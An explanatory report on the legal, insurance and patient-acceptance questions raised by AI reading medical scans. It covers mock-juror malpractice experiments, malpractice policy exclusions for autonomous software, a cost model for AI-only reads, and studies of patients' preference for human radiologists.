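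When a radiologist misses an abnormality, she risks a harsher judgment if the AI flagged it. If the AI missed it too, the experiment detected little benefit to her from having used it. Using AI may still lower her legal risk overall, since she can be sued only when a miss harms a patient. If the software helps her find more cancers, as it did for radiologists in the MASAI screening trial, she will have fewer misses to defend.

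### Telling jurors how often the software is wrong

In two versions of each case, Bernstein's team gave participants an error rate. They set the false omission rate (the share of the software's all-clears that are wrong) at 1 per cent and the false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are wrong) at 50 per cent.

In the brain-bleed case, both figures helped the radiologist considerably. Learning that half of the software's flags were false cut the plaintiff's share from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent, which removed the AI penalty. In the lung cancer case, the same figure cut it only from 78.7 to 73.1 per cent, and the false omission rate lowered it by 7 points. With groups of this size, neither lung cancer change is distinguishable from chance. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes differently, but the experiment can't confirm this.

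Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic, so they feel some sympathy for the radiologist when reminded that AI makes mistakes. This fits the cases in which the AI found the abnormality, but is less convincing when the AI missed it. A juror who believed that AI was nearly perfect should have concluded that a bleed it missed was almost invisible, and should have excused the radiologist without being told the AI's error rate.

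A simpler explanation is that participants used the numbers as evidence. If half of the flags are false, dismissing one looks less reckless. If only 1 per cent of the all-clears are wrong, a scan that the software wrongly cleared was probably hard to read.

But a false omission rate, like Lubarsky's figure of 3 in 10,000 for mammograms, can be low simply because the disease is rare. Jurors would need to know how common bleeds were among the hospital's patients to judge whether the AI's miss was meaningful evidence.

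The false discovery rate also depends on how common the disease is, which could help the defence in screening cases. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 women, about 19 of every 20 flags from the software were false. A radiologist sued for dismissing a correct flag on a mammogram could give the jury that figure. The plaintiff's lawyer would answer that her job was to find the one correct flag in 20. No version of the experiment included opposing lawyers, so it can't show which argument would win.

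### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein's team then asked whether the radiologist could protect herself by changing the order of her work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse, so they ordered a CT scan first. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

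Half of the participants (142) read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of these, 106 sided with the patient, or about 75 per cent. The other 140 read that she had looked at the scan twice, first without the AI's result and then with it, and reached the same conclusion both times. Only 74 of them sided with the patient, or about 53 per cent.

The 53 per cent is close to the share who sided with the patient when no AI was used, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The researchers call the second arrangement a double read, but it has one radiologist read twice, whereas European screening uses two independent radiologists.

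In the experiment, the radiologist who read the scan twice both spent more time on it and formed an opinion before the software could influence her. Either could have persuaded participants that she was careful. Which one did matters to a hospital because reading every scan twice takes time. Bernstein describes this in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to settle for itself.

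PRAIM's safety-net alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious, which suggests an arrangement that takes less work. If jurors value the radiologist's early opinion, this design would provide most of the legal protection for a small part of the extra work. It would also prompt a second look in the cases most likely to end in court, in case jurors value that instead.

### Following advice about a drug dose

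Other experiments suggest that jurors rarely punish a physician for taking AI's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the legal analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen, under which physicians are safest from liability when they give standard care, whatever the AI recommends. The study used a drug-dosing case rather than a radiology one, in which a hospital's AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose to a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer.

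Each participant read one of four versions of the story. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples of American and German adults and with German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts rely on juries. The table gives the average ratings. The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.

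| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

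In the 2020 sample, following the AI's advice raised the physician's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. Participants therefore gave nearly twice as much weight to agreement with the AI as to customary treatment. Under the rule that Price, Gerke and Cohen set out, the physician who gave the non-standard dose on the AI's advice should be liable, and the one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose should not. Participants, however, rated the first physician as somewhat more reasonable than the second.

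The pattern held among Americans in 2023 but was much weaker. Following the AI added 0.42 points and following standard care added 0.29. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. German adults gave more weight to standard care than to the AI. German physicians judged most leniently and seemed to give more weight to the AI's advice, though their sample was small and the results were less certain.

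Tobia and colleagues also asked participants whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and the answers followed the same pattern. This may explain why participants seldom penalised a physician for accepting AI advice. The story described an approved system that the hospital used routinely, so participants seem to have taken its recommendation as a sign of what careful physicians do. If so, they treated the advice as part of the standard of care without any expert telling them it was.

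In all of these stories, as in Bernstein's cases, the patient came to harm, so the AI's advice was bad if the physician accepted it and good if the physician rejected it. Both sets of experiments found that people judge a doctor more harshly when the AI was right and the doctor was wrong than when both were wrong. Only Bernstein's included a version without AI, which showed that the difference came mostly from a penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Without such a version, the dosing studies can't show that accepting AI advice is safer than never having received any, and Tobia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about whether hospitals should adopt AI.

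The dosing results also apply imperfectly to radiology. A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag looks to a juror like someone who was shown the tumour and still didn't see it, whereas a physician who rejects a recommended dose has considered it and chosen another.

### Whether the radiologist is a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* describes how humans can absorb the blame when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone, in her account, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. She argues that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, much of the blame fell on operators who had limited control over what the automation did and what it showed them.

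In the versions that produced the AI penalty, the software worked and the radiologist made the mistake. She could see the same image and had the authority to accept the software's flag. Participants may have judged her too harshly, but they were not blaming her for a machine's failure.

The versions in which the radiologist and the software both missed the abnormality come closer to Elish's idea. Participants sided against the radiologist about as often as when she had worked without the software. However, they were asked only about her, so a juror who thought the developer deserved most of the blame could still answer that she had failed in her duty.

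In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to divide fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI itself. The four scenarios, which included a fake kidnapping and a leaked manuscript, were not medical. About 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than to the company.

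This is the kind of transfer Elish describes, and a radiologist working with a hospital's software resembles the user in those stories. But the estimate is uncertain, given its wide range, and there may be better reasons to blame a licensed professional with a duty to the patient than an ordinary chatbot user.

*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while physicians more often pointed to developers and institutions. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

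Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, a 2025 opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, that assistive AI adds to physicians' burden because society expects them to have an almost superhuman ability to know when to rely on the software and when to overrule it. Their argument is strongest for the things a radiologist doesn't control, such as the threshold for a flag, the number of false alarms and the time she has for each scan.

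### Agreeing with the software to be safe

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatments mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. If jurors punish radiologists for overruling a correct flag, a cautious radiologist could accept flags she thinks are false and send more patients for further scans and biopsies. Baird believes this incentive already exists. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients then suffer anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary follow-up.

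A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive might be. Suppose that a radiologist recommends another scan only to avoid a lawsuit, and does so whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 4 per cent. In the brain-bleed experiment, a correct AI flag raised the share of participants siding with the plaintiff from 56.3 to 72.9 per cent, a factor of about 1.3. If her chance of losing in court rises by the same factor, her threshold for recommending another scan should fall to 3.1 per cent.

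That change is modest, but the flag could matter more by making a lawsuit more likely. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings in their image archives, where a patient's lawyer could find a flag that the radiologist's report never mentioned. The radiologist also pays almost nothing herself for an unnecessary follow-up scan, so even a small legal risk may be enough to make her recommend one.

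In one survey of breast imagers, over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. One was concerned about how documenting their acceptance or rejection of an AI's recommendation might affect liability, and all ten worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could be negligent. Fear of lawsuits may therefore make some physicians more inclined to question the software.

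There is little evidence that radiologists accept AI flags to protect themselves. If they did, they should recall healthy women more often when AI is introduced. That did not happen in MASAI, where specificity was the same with and without AI. In PRAIM, the recall rate fell slightly, and radiologists rejected more than half of the safety-net alerts. But neither study is a good test of American fears about liability. Sweden, where MASAI took place, compensates most injured patients without requiring proof of fault, and malpractice cases in Germany, where PRAIM took place, depend on court-appointed experts.

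Fenton and colleagues found that American clinics that adopted older computer-aided detection software had lower specificity and did about a fifth more biopsies. This looks more like defensive medicine, but the software marked many harmless spots, and radiologists who took the marks seriously would have ordered more biopsies even if nobody could sue them.

Laboratory results make it even harder to blame the law. Dratsch's radiologists followed many wrong suggestions from what they believed was an AI, although they faced no lawsuit in the experiment. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would have to give radiologists the same scans and software and change only the legal risk. They might find that legal risk has benefits as well as harms. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes a theory that clinicians who share responsibility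 feel less accountable and check AI's output less carefully.

### From a short story to a verdict

Mock jurors in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone, without hearing opposing experts, seeing a scan or deliberating with other jurors. In the 2020 dosing study, the researchers excluded about a third of those who finished because they failed the comprehension checks. A real jury could include such people, but including them in the analysis did not change the results.

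The baseline also looks too high. Between 56 and 65 per cent of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, yet American physicians win most jury malpractice cases. Expert testimony for the defence may explain part of the gap, and settlement probably explains much of the rest, since insurers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. The differences between versions are therefore more credible than the percentages.

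Deliberation could enlarge those differences. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like Bernstein's participants. If 56.3 per cent of such people favour the patient, at least seven of the 12 will start on the patient's side in about 56 per cent of juries. If 72.9 per cent do, as when the AI had found the bleed, that will happen in about 92 per cent of juries. Juries often reach the verdict that most jurors favoured at the start, so a 17-point difference among individuals could become a much larger one among verdicts. But deliberation might also reduce the penalty, for instance if one juror points out that the software raises many false alarms. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

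Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but jurors' attitudes still matter because each side compares a proposed settlement with what it expects at trial. Brian Sheppard, a Seton Hall law professor who worked on the 2026 experiment, told Penn State that such results can help a hospital decide whether to settle, buy an AI product or require a particular workflow. If lawyers expect jurors to impose the AI penalty, that expectation can increase the settlement a patient receives.

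### A hospital with no radiologist to blame

In all the radiology experiments, participants judged a radiologist who had read the scan. A hospital considering Katz's plan needs to know how jurors would react if software had cleared a woman's mammogram and no radiologist had looked at it. Bernstein's results don't show this, and in one respect they support removing the radiologist. Mock jurors were harshest when the AI had found the abnormality and a human had dismissed it, which can't happen if software alone reports the scan.

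The remaining lawsuits would be about findings that the software missed. The nearest evidence on how people would judge the hospital is a 2026 study by Choi and colleagues of public reactions to harm involving AI. According to a summary by Dina and colleagues, people blamed institutions more after such events unless clinicians visibly engaged with the system's output. If jurors react the same way, keeping a radiologist would help protect the hospital as well as the patient. But because the engagement had to be visible, a signature might not be enough if jurors learned that the radiologist had never opened the scan.

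Nguyen and colleagues cite older research by Hans, who found that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. She found no support for the simple theory that they do so because corporations can afford to pay. Jurors could therefore judge a hospital more strictly than a radiologist for missing the same cancer, even if the hospital's software was more accurate.

Dina and colleagues plan to measure how blame shifts as AI becomes more independent. They will ask about 300 Romanian adults to divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty in four stories about facial surgery. Even in the most automated story, a surgeon reviews the AI's plan and rarely changes it.

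Researchers could easily run a direct test using Bernstein's method. They could describe the same missed cancer to every participant, make the hospital the defendant, and vary whether a radiologist, a radiologist with AI or AI alone had read the scan. They should also tell some participants that the software misses fewer cancers than radiologists do, because the hospital would base its defence on that evidence. That defence could backfire, since jurors would also learn from the figures that the hospital knew in advance that the software would miss some cancers.

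## Insurance and the hospital's financial calculation

When a patient wins or settles a malpractice claim, an insurer usually pays the damages, up to the policy limit. A hospital that wants to drop the radiologist therefore has to find out whether its insurance would still pay claims over a missed cancer, and what that coverage would cost.

### What a malpractice policy covers

A malpractice insurer agrees to defend a doctor or hospital against claims of injury from medical care and to pay any damages. American insurers can base their policies on standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). The California Department of Insurance's *Letter Brief Filed at the Invitation of the Court* (2024) reproduces the 2008 editions of two of these forms, one for hospitals and one for physicians.

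Under the hospital form, the insurer pays for injuries caused by a "medical incident", which means any act or omission in providing, or failing to provide, professional health care services to the hospital's patients. The form doesn't mention AI or require a physician to have taken part.

A hospital sued over an AI-only read could reasonably argue that this wording covers it. Reading a scan is a health care service, and leaving out the radiologist is arguably an omission in providing it. The insurer could reply that a program's output is not a person's act, and that buying software is a business decision, not a professional service. American courts tend to interpret unclear insurance clauses in the policyholder's favour, but the hospital would find out whether it was covered only after a patient had sued.

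The physician form is less favourable to AI-only reads. It covers an individual doctor only for injuries arising from her profession as a physician, and a medical practice only if the injury was caused by a "person" for whose acts or omissions the practice is legally responsible. To be covered, a radiology group that let software report scans alone would have to identify such a person, perhaps the partner who chose the software or set its threshold.

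A hospital could also lose cover because of what it told the insurer when it bought the policy. Under the ISO forms, the insurer issues the policy relying on the buyer's statements. If a hospital had stated that radiologists read all its scans and then stopped using them for some, the insurer would have grounds to dispute a claim. Insurers and their customers can also change the standard terms through endorsements, which are amendments attached to a policy, according to the California Department of Insurance. An insurer that wanted to exclude AI-only reads would probably use an endorsement.

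### The exclusion for diagnoses by software

Mousa reports that insurers' standard contract language often limits cover to interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed and authenticated. The clause she quotes also excludes cover for "diagnoses generated autonomously by software". If most malpractice policies contained that clause, it would largely explain why hospitals keep the radiologist's signature.

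Others have repeated the quotation, including the laboratory-industry newsletter Dark Daily, which attributes it to "one malpractice policy" without naming the policy. The wording is not in either ISO form, and no published policy is known to contain it. An insurer may have used it in a private contract, but there is no good evidence that it is standard.

Mousa's other example, the "Absolute AI Exclusion" from the insurer Berkley, is real but concerns insurance other than malpractice. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Berkley introduced it in 2025 for three types of policy. Directors and officers insurance covers executives sued over how they run an organisation, fiduciary insurance covers people who manage employee benefit plans, and errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in professional services. The last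 is the closest to malpractice insurance, but insurers normally sell the two separately.

Even if Berkley's AI exclusion appeared in a malpractice policy, it would give a hospital no reason to keep the radiologist's signature. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Wording that broad would also exclude claims over a scan that a radiologist had read with AI's help and signed, so the hospital could avoid the exclusion only by not using AI.

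ISO has also written exclusions for generative AI, with a January 2026 edition date, for commercial general liability policies, which cover risks such as a visitor's fall, and for policies on a company's products. The exclusions define generative AI to include any trained system able to create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly covers software that drafts reports, and an insurer might argue that it covers a program that only scores mammograms. The product exclusion could affect hospitals indirectly, because an AI company whose insurer adopted it might have to pay for patients' injuries itself, and its promise to compensate a hospital would be worth less. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions.

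The closest documented match to Mousa's clause comes from the Medical Protection Society in Britain, which had warned about doctors' liability for AI. Under its *New position* (2025), updated in April 2026, the society offers members assistance with claims involving AI only if a human remains the decision maker. It excludes "fully autonomous" systems, which it defines as those where a clinician does not maintain oversight or final decision-making authority. It also excludes claims arising from defects in the AI itself.

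This is good evidence that a major provider of malpractice protection treats AI-only reads differently. But the society protects individual members, and its terms don't show what American hospital insurers do. Its definition is also unclear about a radiologist who monitors the software's overall results without opening each scan. That radiologist would have some oversight but wouldn't make the final decision about any patient.

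### What insurers offer

The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that it would still defend a physician, and potentially pay damages, if AI had played a role in a claim. She again discussed the company's support for physicians as new technologies arrive in its February 2026 video, *How Is AI Changing Malpractice Insurance and Risk?* These assurances concern physicians who use AI, whereas an AI-only read involves no physician for the insurer to defend.

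Srivastava also told Medical Economics that some other insurers were introducing special AI cover or policy amendments for practices that rely heavily on AI. These may distinguish FDA-approved tools from experimental ones. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers renewing policies for 2026 may narrow their cover through definitions or application questions instead of an obvious AI exclusion. A hospital that found no such exclusion in its policy would still need to ask its insurer, preferably in writing, whether AI-only reads are covered.

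The position is clearer for English NHS hospitals because the state covers their negligence claims. Under NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, its schemes cover the full range of NHS clinical services, including those that use AI. The guidance lists no exclusion for autonomous systems, but it describes AI as supporting clinical judgment rather than replacing it, unless someone has explicitly authorised otherwise.

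Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. National Law Review mentions products from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with the Lloyd's insurance market. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Corgi offers cover for failures of autonomous systems as an addition to technology companies' errors and omissions policies. That cover could help an AI company pay a claim, but it isn't malpractice insurance for a hospital.

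Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself (Fortune, 2026), which is closer to what a hospital would need. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The AI then handles renewals independently, and the company samples 10 per cent for safety. The pilot covers 190 common medications and excludes injectables and drugs for pain management and ADHD, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Doctronic's policy suggests that insurers will cover autonomous medical AI when the task is narrow and a doctor has checked a sample of its work. Renewing a prescription that a patient already takes is probably much less risky than clearing a scan that may show a new cancer, so insuring AI that reads scans could cost far more.

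### One defect, many claims

Mousa argues that insurers have reason to be wary of autonomous AI even if it is accurate on average, because one broken algorithm can harm many patients at once. Insurers call this correlated loss. Medical Protection similarly advises AI producers to consider "multiple serial claims" from a single fault.

Suppose a hospital's radiologists read 100,000 scans a year, and each read has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a paid claim. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer expects 10 claims a year with a standard deviation of about 3, so most years have between 4 and 16. Now suppose software with the same ordinary error rate replaces the radiologists, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of a hidden defect that causes 500 more claims. This risk adds only 5 claims to the yearly average but raises the standard deviation to about 50.

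Insurers normally deal with uncertainty by covering many customers. Ten hospitals with unrelated errors would produce an average of 100 claims a year with a standard deviation of 10, which makes the total much more predictable relative to its size. That doesn't work if all ten use the same defective software. They would have a 1 per cent chance of 5,000 extra claims, and the standard deviation would still be more than three times the average. An insurer could reduce the problem by covering hospitals that use different programs, as long as those programs don't share faults.

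Past claims would be a poor guide to the premium. Software with this defect risk has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, so ten years without one would hardly distinguish it from software with no such risk. The insurer would have to rely on engineering evidence, such as how quickly the hospital would notice a drift in the software's scores.

The hospital would carry much of this risk even with insurance. Under the ISO hospital form, an aggregate limit caps what the insurer pays for a year's injuries, however many patients sue. If the limit were $20 million and the average claim $500,000, the coverage would run out after 40 claims. The insurer's duty to defend the hospital would end then too, and the hospital would have to defend and pay the remaining claims itself, about 470 of them in the bad year.

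Five hundred claims is an extreme assumption for breast screening. At the cancer rate in the earlier example, 100,000 mammograms would include 600 cancers, so the software would have to miss nearly all of them and nearly every affected patient would have to win compensation. If the defect caused 50 claims, it would add half a claim to the yearly average and raise the standard deviation from about 3 to about 6, which an insurer could cope with fairly easily. Whether AI is exceptionally hard to insure therefore depends on how long a serious defect could go unnoticed.

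### When an AI-only read would pay

An AI-only read makes financial sense for a hospital if

S > d × L + C

S is the saving per read after paying for the software and its monitoring, d is the added chance that a read leads to a paid claim, and L is the average size of such a claim, including legal costs. C is any increase in the cost of insurance beyond the expected claims, such as the insurer's charge for taking on an uncertain risk. Including the whole premium in C would count the expected claims twice.

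Mousa reports that radiologists earn an average of $520,000 a year. If we assume that a radiologist reads 15,000 scans a year, she costs about $35 a scan. If we also assume that software and monitoring cost $10 a scan, the saving is about $25 a scan. This calculation counts all her pay as the cost of reading scans, although she also does other work that the hospital would still need someone to do.

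*Affordability and Availability of Medical Professional Liability Insurance Public Hearing*, a presentation by the malpractice insurer MCIC, charts payments made on behalf of American physicians. The number of payments has fallen sharply over three decades, while their average cost has risen. The chart's scale for average cost ends at $600,000, so $500,000 is a plausible round figure for the size of a claim. But the data cover all specialties, and claims over missed cancers may cost more.

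The table starts from these figures and an assumed $5 for C, then changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the number of extra paid claims at which the hospital would break even.

| Assumption | Saving per read | Extra cost of cover per read | Average claim | Extra claims per 100,000 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $25 | $5 | $500,000 | 4 |
| Radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year | $42 | $5 | $500,000 | 7.4 |
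| Radiologist reads 26,000 scans a year | $10 | $5 | $500,000 | 1 |
| Claims cost twice as much | $25 | $5 | $1,000,000 | 2 |
| Cover costs four times as much | $25 | $20 | $500,000 | 1 |

In the starting case, the hospital could accept a rise from 10 paid claims a year to 14. The 500-claim defect would raise the average to 15, so the hospital would lose money by removing the radiologist even if the software were as accurate as she was on ordinary scans. With the 50-claim defect, the hospital would save money by removing her.

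Better software could also reduce ordinary claims. If it cut them from 10 to 8, the average would rise only to 13, so the hospital would save money even with the risk of the larger defect. But paid claims could rise even if the software missed fewer cancers. If it missed 20 per cent fewer, but each miss was 50 per cent more likely to end in a payment because no doctor had read the image, the hospital would pay 12 ordinary claims instead of 10. Nobody has measured how jurors would treat such a hospital, so this part of the calculation is largely guesswork.

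The averages also don't show how unevenly the gains and losses would arrive. In most years the hospital would save $2.5 million, before paying for extra insurance, but in the rare bad year it would face about $250 million in additional claims. A large hospital system might survive that, but Sandra Scott's small Brooklyn hospital, where she said replacing radiologists would be a game-changer, probably could not.

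Where an independent radiology group collects the fees for its own reads, the hospital has no pay to save, and S is negative.

### When the signature only moves the loss

A radiologist's signature can protect a hospital's finances without preventing any injuries. If a radiologist signs off on a scan in which both she and the software missed a cancer, the patient suffers the same harm as he would have from an AI-only read, but the radiologist's insurer may pay the damages instead of the hospital's.

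If the hospital employs the radiologist, her signature doesn't shift the cost of a claim to another insurer. The ISO hospital form covers employees under the hospital's policy, and the same limits apply however many people a patient sues. Her signature might make coverage more certain, since a doctor's misreading is clearly a medical incident, but the hospital's insurer would still pay.

An independent radiologist has her own insurance policy. Suppose defective software misses 500 cancers, and 20 independent radiologists sign the reports without noticing. If each policy has a $3 million annual limit, together they can pay up to $60 million towards the claims. This doesn't reduce the loss, but it makes more insurance available to cover it, which benefits the hospital and patients who might otherwise go uncompensated.

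The hospital may still have to pay if the radiologists' limits run out, or if a patient proves that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring the software. A hospital that agreed by contract to cover a software company's losses might also have to do so without insurance, because the ISO form excludes liability that a hospital accepts only by agreement. NHS Resolution advises NHS bodies to make manufacturers hold adequate cover and to have a clear way to recover money from them after a claim. American hospitals may struggle to get such terms. The Rad AI radiologist who replied to Katz in AuntMinnie says that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnosis.

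England offers a rough test of whether insurance explains why hospitals keep the human check. The state covers negligence claims against NHS hospitals, so they can't shift the cost to a radiologist's private insurer. They still have people evaluate X-rays and mammograms, as British radiation law requires. The human check can therefore persist without that insurance incentive, although insurance may matter more in the United States.

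Even where the signature shifts the loss to the radiologist's insurer, the hospital's saving may not last. If AI lets a radiologist sign twice as many reports a year at the same error rate, her insurer can expect about twice as many claims and will eventually charge her more. She or her group would then have reason to ask the hospital for more money.

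## Why patients want a human doctor, and how firmly

Hospitals might also keep radiologists because patients want them. A woman who asks for a real doctor to read her mammogram could want any of four things, and a hospital could provide some of them without having a radiologist read every scan.

A patient may want a human doctor because she believes a doctor is more accurate than software, in which case good evidence of the software's accuracy should change her mind. She may also want somebody to consider what is particular about her, such as a scar from an old operation or a sister with breast cancer. A radiologist can do that by checking the patient's record along with the scan, and software might do some of it if its makers designed it to use the same information.

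The woman may want someone to explain the result. Radiologists seldom do this for a normal screening mammogram, and a nurse or family doctor could explain an AI's result about as well as they explain a radiologist's. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients saw 44 per cent of radiology reports before the doctor who had ordered the scan did. Morris Panner, president of the imaging company Intelerad, gave his report to a chatbot and got the reply that he was probably fine but might want to ask a doctor a question or two.

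Or she may want someone to answer for a mistake. *Bridging Pixels and Practice*, a 2026 review of AI in mammography, reports that women worry about who is accountable for AI's diagnostic errors. A hospital can pay compensation and investigate the error, but the patient may want a named person who can apologise or face discipline.

### The fear of being treated as an average case

The best-known experiments on this subject suggest that patients prefer a human doctor because they want individual attention. In the first experiment in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment and told all of them that the provider had been right in 82 to 85 per cent of past cases. Forty per cent signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with 26 per cent when it was a computer.

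In later experiments, people were willing to pay less for care from an automated provider. They also gave less weight to differences in performance when one of the providers was automated, so a computer with a better record gained less support than a doctor with the same record would have. The reluctance appeared in procedures ranging from skin cancer screening to pacemaker surgery, according to the researchers' article, excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Andrea Bonezzi's joint research on consumers’ receptivity to medical AI*.

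Longoni and colleagues attribute the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will take less account of a patient's own characteristics and circumstances than a person would. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The finding about other people's care especially supports their account, because participants who merely thought computers inaccurate should have objected to that care too.

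This is harder to apply to breast screening. A radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram without meeting the woman and spends well under a minute on it, so an AI-only read would take away little personal attention. Women may think they get more attention than they do, or they may want a radiologist for another reason.

*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed the data and objected to the claim that people always prefer a human. It showed that participants preferred the human only when the two providers had performed equally well, and clearly preferred the AI when it had the better record. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed only that people resist AI when all else is equal. On their account, people count automation against a provider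 but will accept it if the provider is sufficiently better in some other way, such as accuracy.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. If people will accept automation in return for greater accuracy, a hospital could win many patients over with convincing evidence that its software reads scans better than its radiologists. But participants in the experiments simply read each provider's record, while real patients would have to trust a hospital or company to report it honestly.

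In later experiments, Juravle, Boudouraki and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in artificial intelligence for medical diagnoses*, also found that people trusted a diagnosis less when it came from AI. Telling them that the AI outperformed the doctor did not raise their trust, which fits poorly with Pezzo and Beckstead's result. The gap in trust closed when participants could choose between the AI and the doctor and the researchers nudged them towards the AI. Trust in a diagnosis and choice of a provider are different measures, so both results may be right.

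Another later study suggests that a doctor's involvement may not remove the resistance. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave people identical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed it came from AI, even if they believed a doctor had worked with the AI. The study tested written advice, not scans, but it suggests that a radiologist's signature might not fully reassure a patient who learns that software was involved.

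Patients may also prefer human doctors partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people know much less than they think about how doctors reach a diagnosis. They find algorithms harder to understand, which makes them more reluctant to use them. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing. Few patients could say how a radiologist tells a harmless shadow from a tumour, so they are partly mistaken in thinking they understand the doctor better than the machine.

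Anxiety about health can also lower trust in an AI's diagnosis. Gaczek, Pozharliev and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to AI in General Health Care*, weakened that effect by telling people how many satisfied customers recommended the service. A hospital could easily advertise that number, but it doesn't measure how many cancers the software misses.

### What women say about their mammograms

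Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, surveyed 518 women who came for screening at a Texas medical centre in 2023. Only 4 per cent accepted AI reading mammograms alone, while 71 per cent wanted it as a second reader beside a radiologist. More women wanted a radiologist to check AI's findings than wanted AI to check a radiologist's. If AI reported an abnormality, 89 per cent of those who answered wanted a radiologist to review it, whereas 51 per cent wanted AI to review an abnormality reported by a radiologist.

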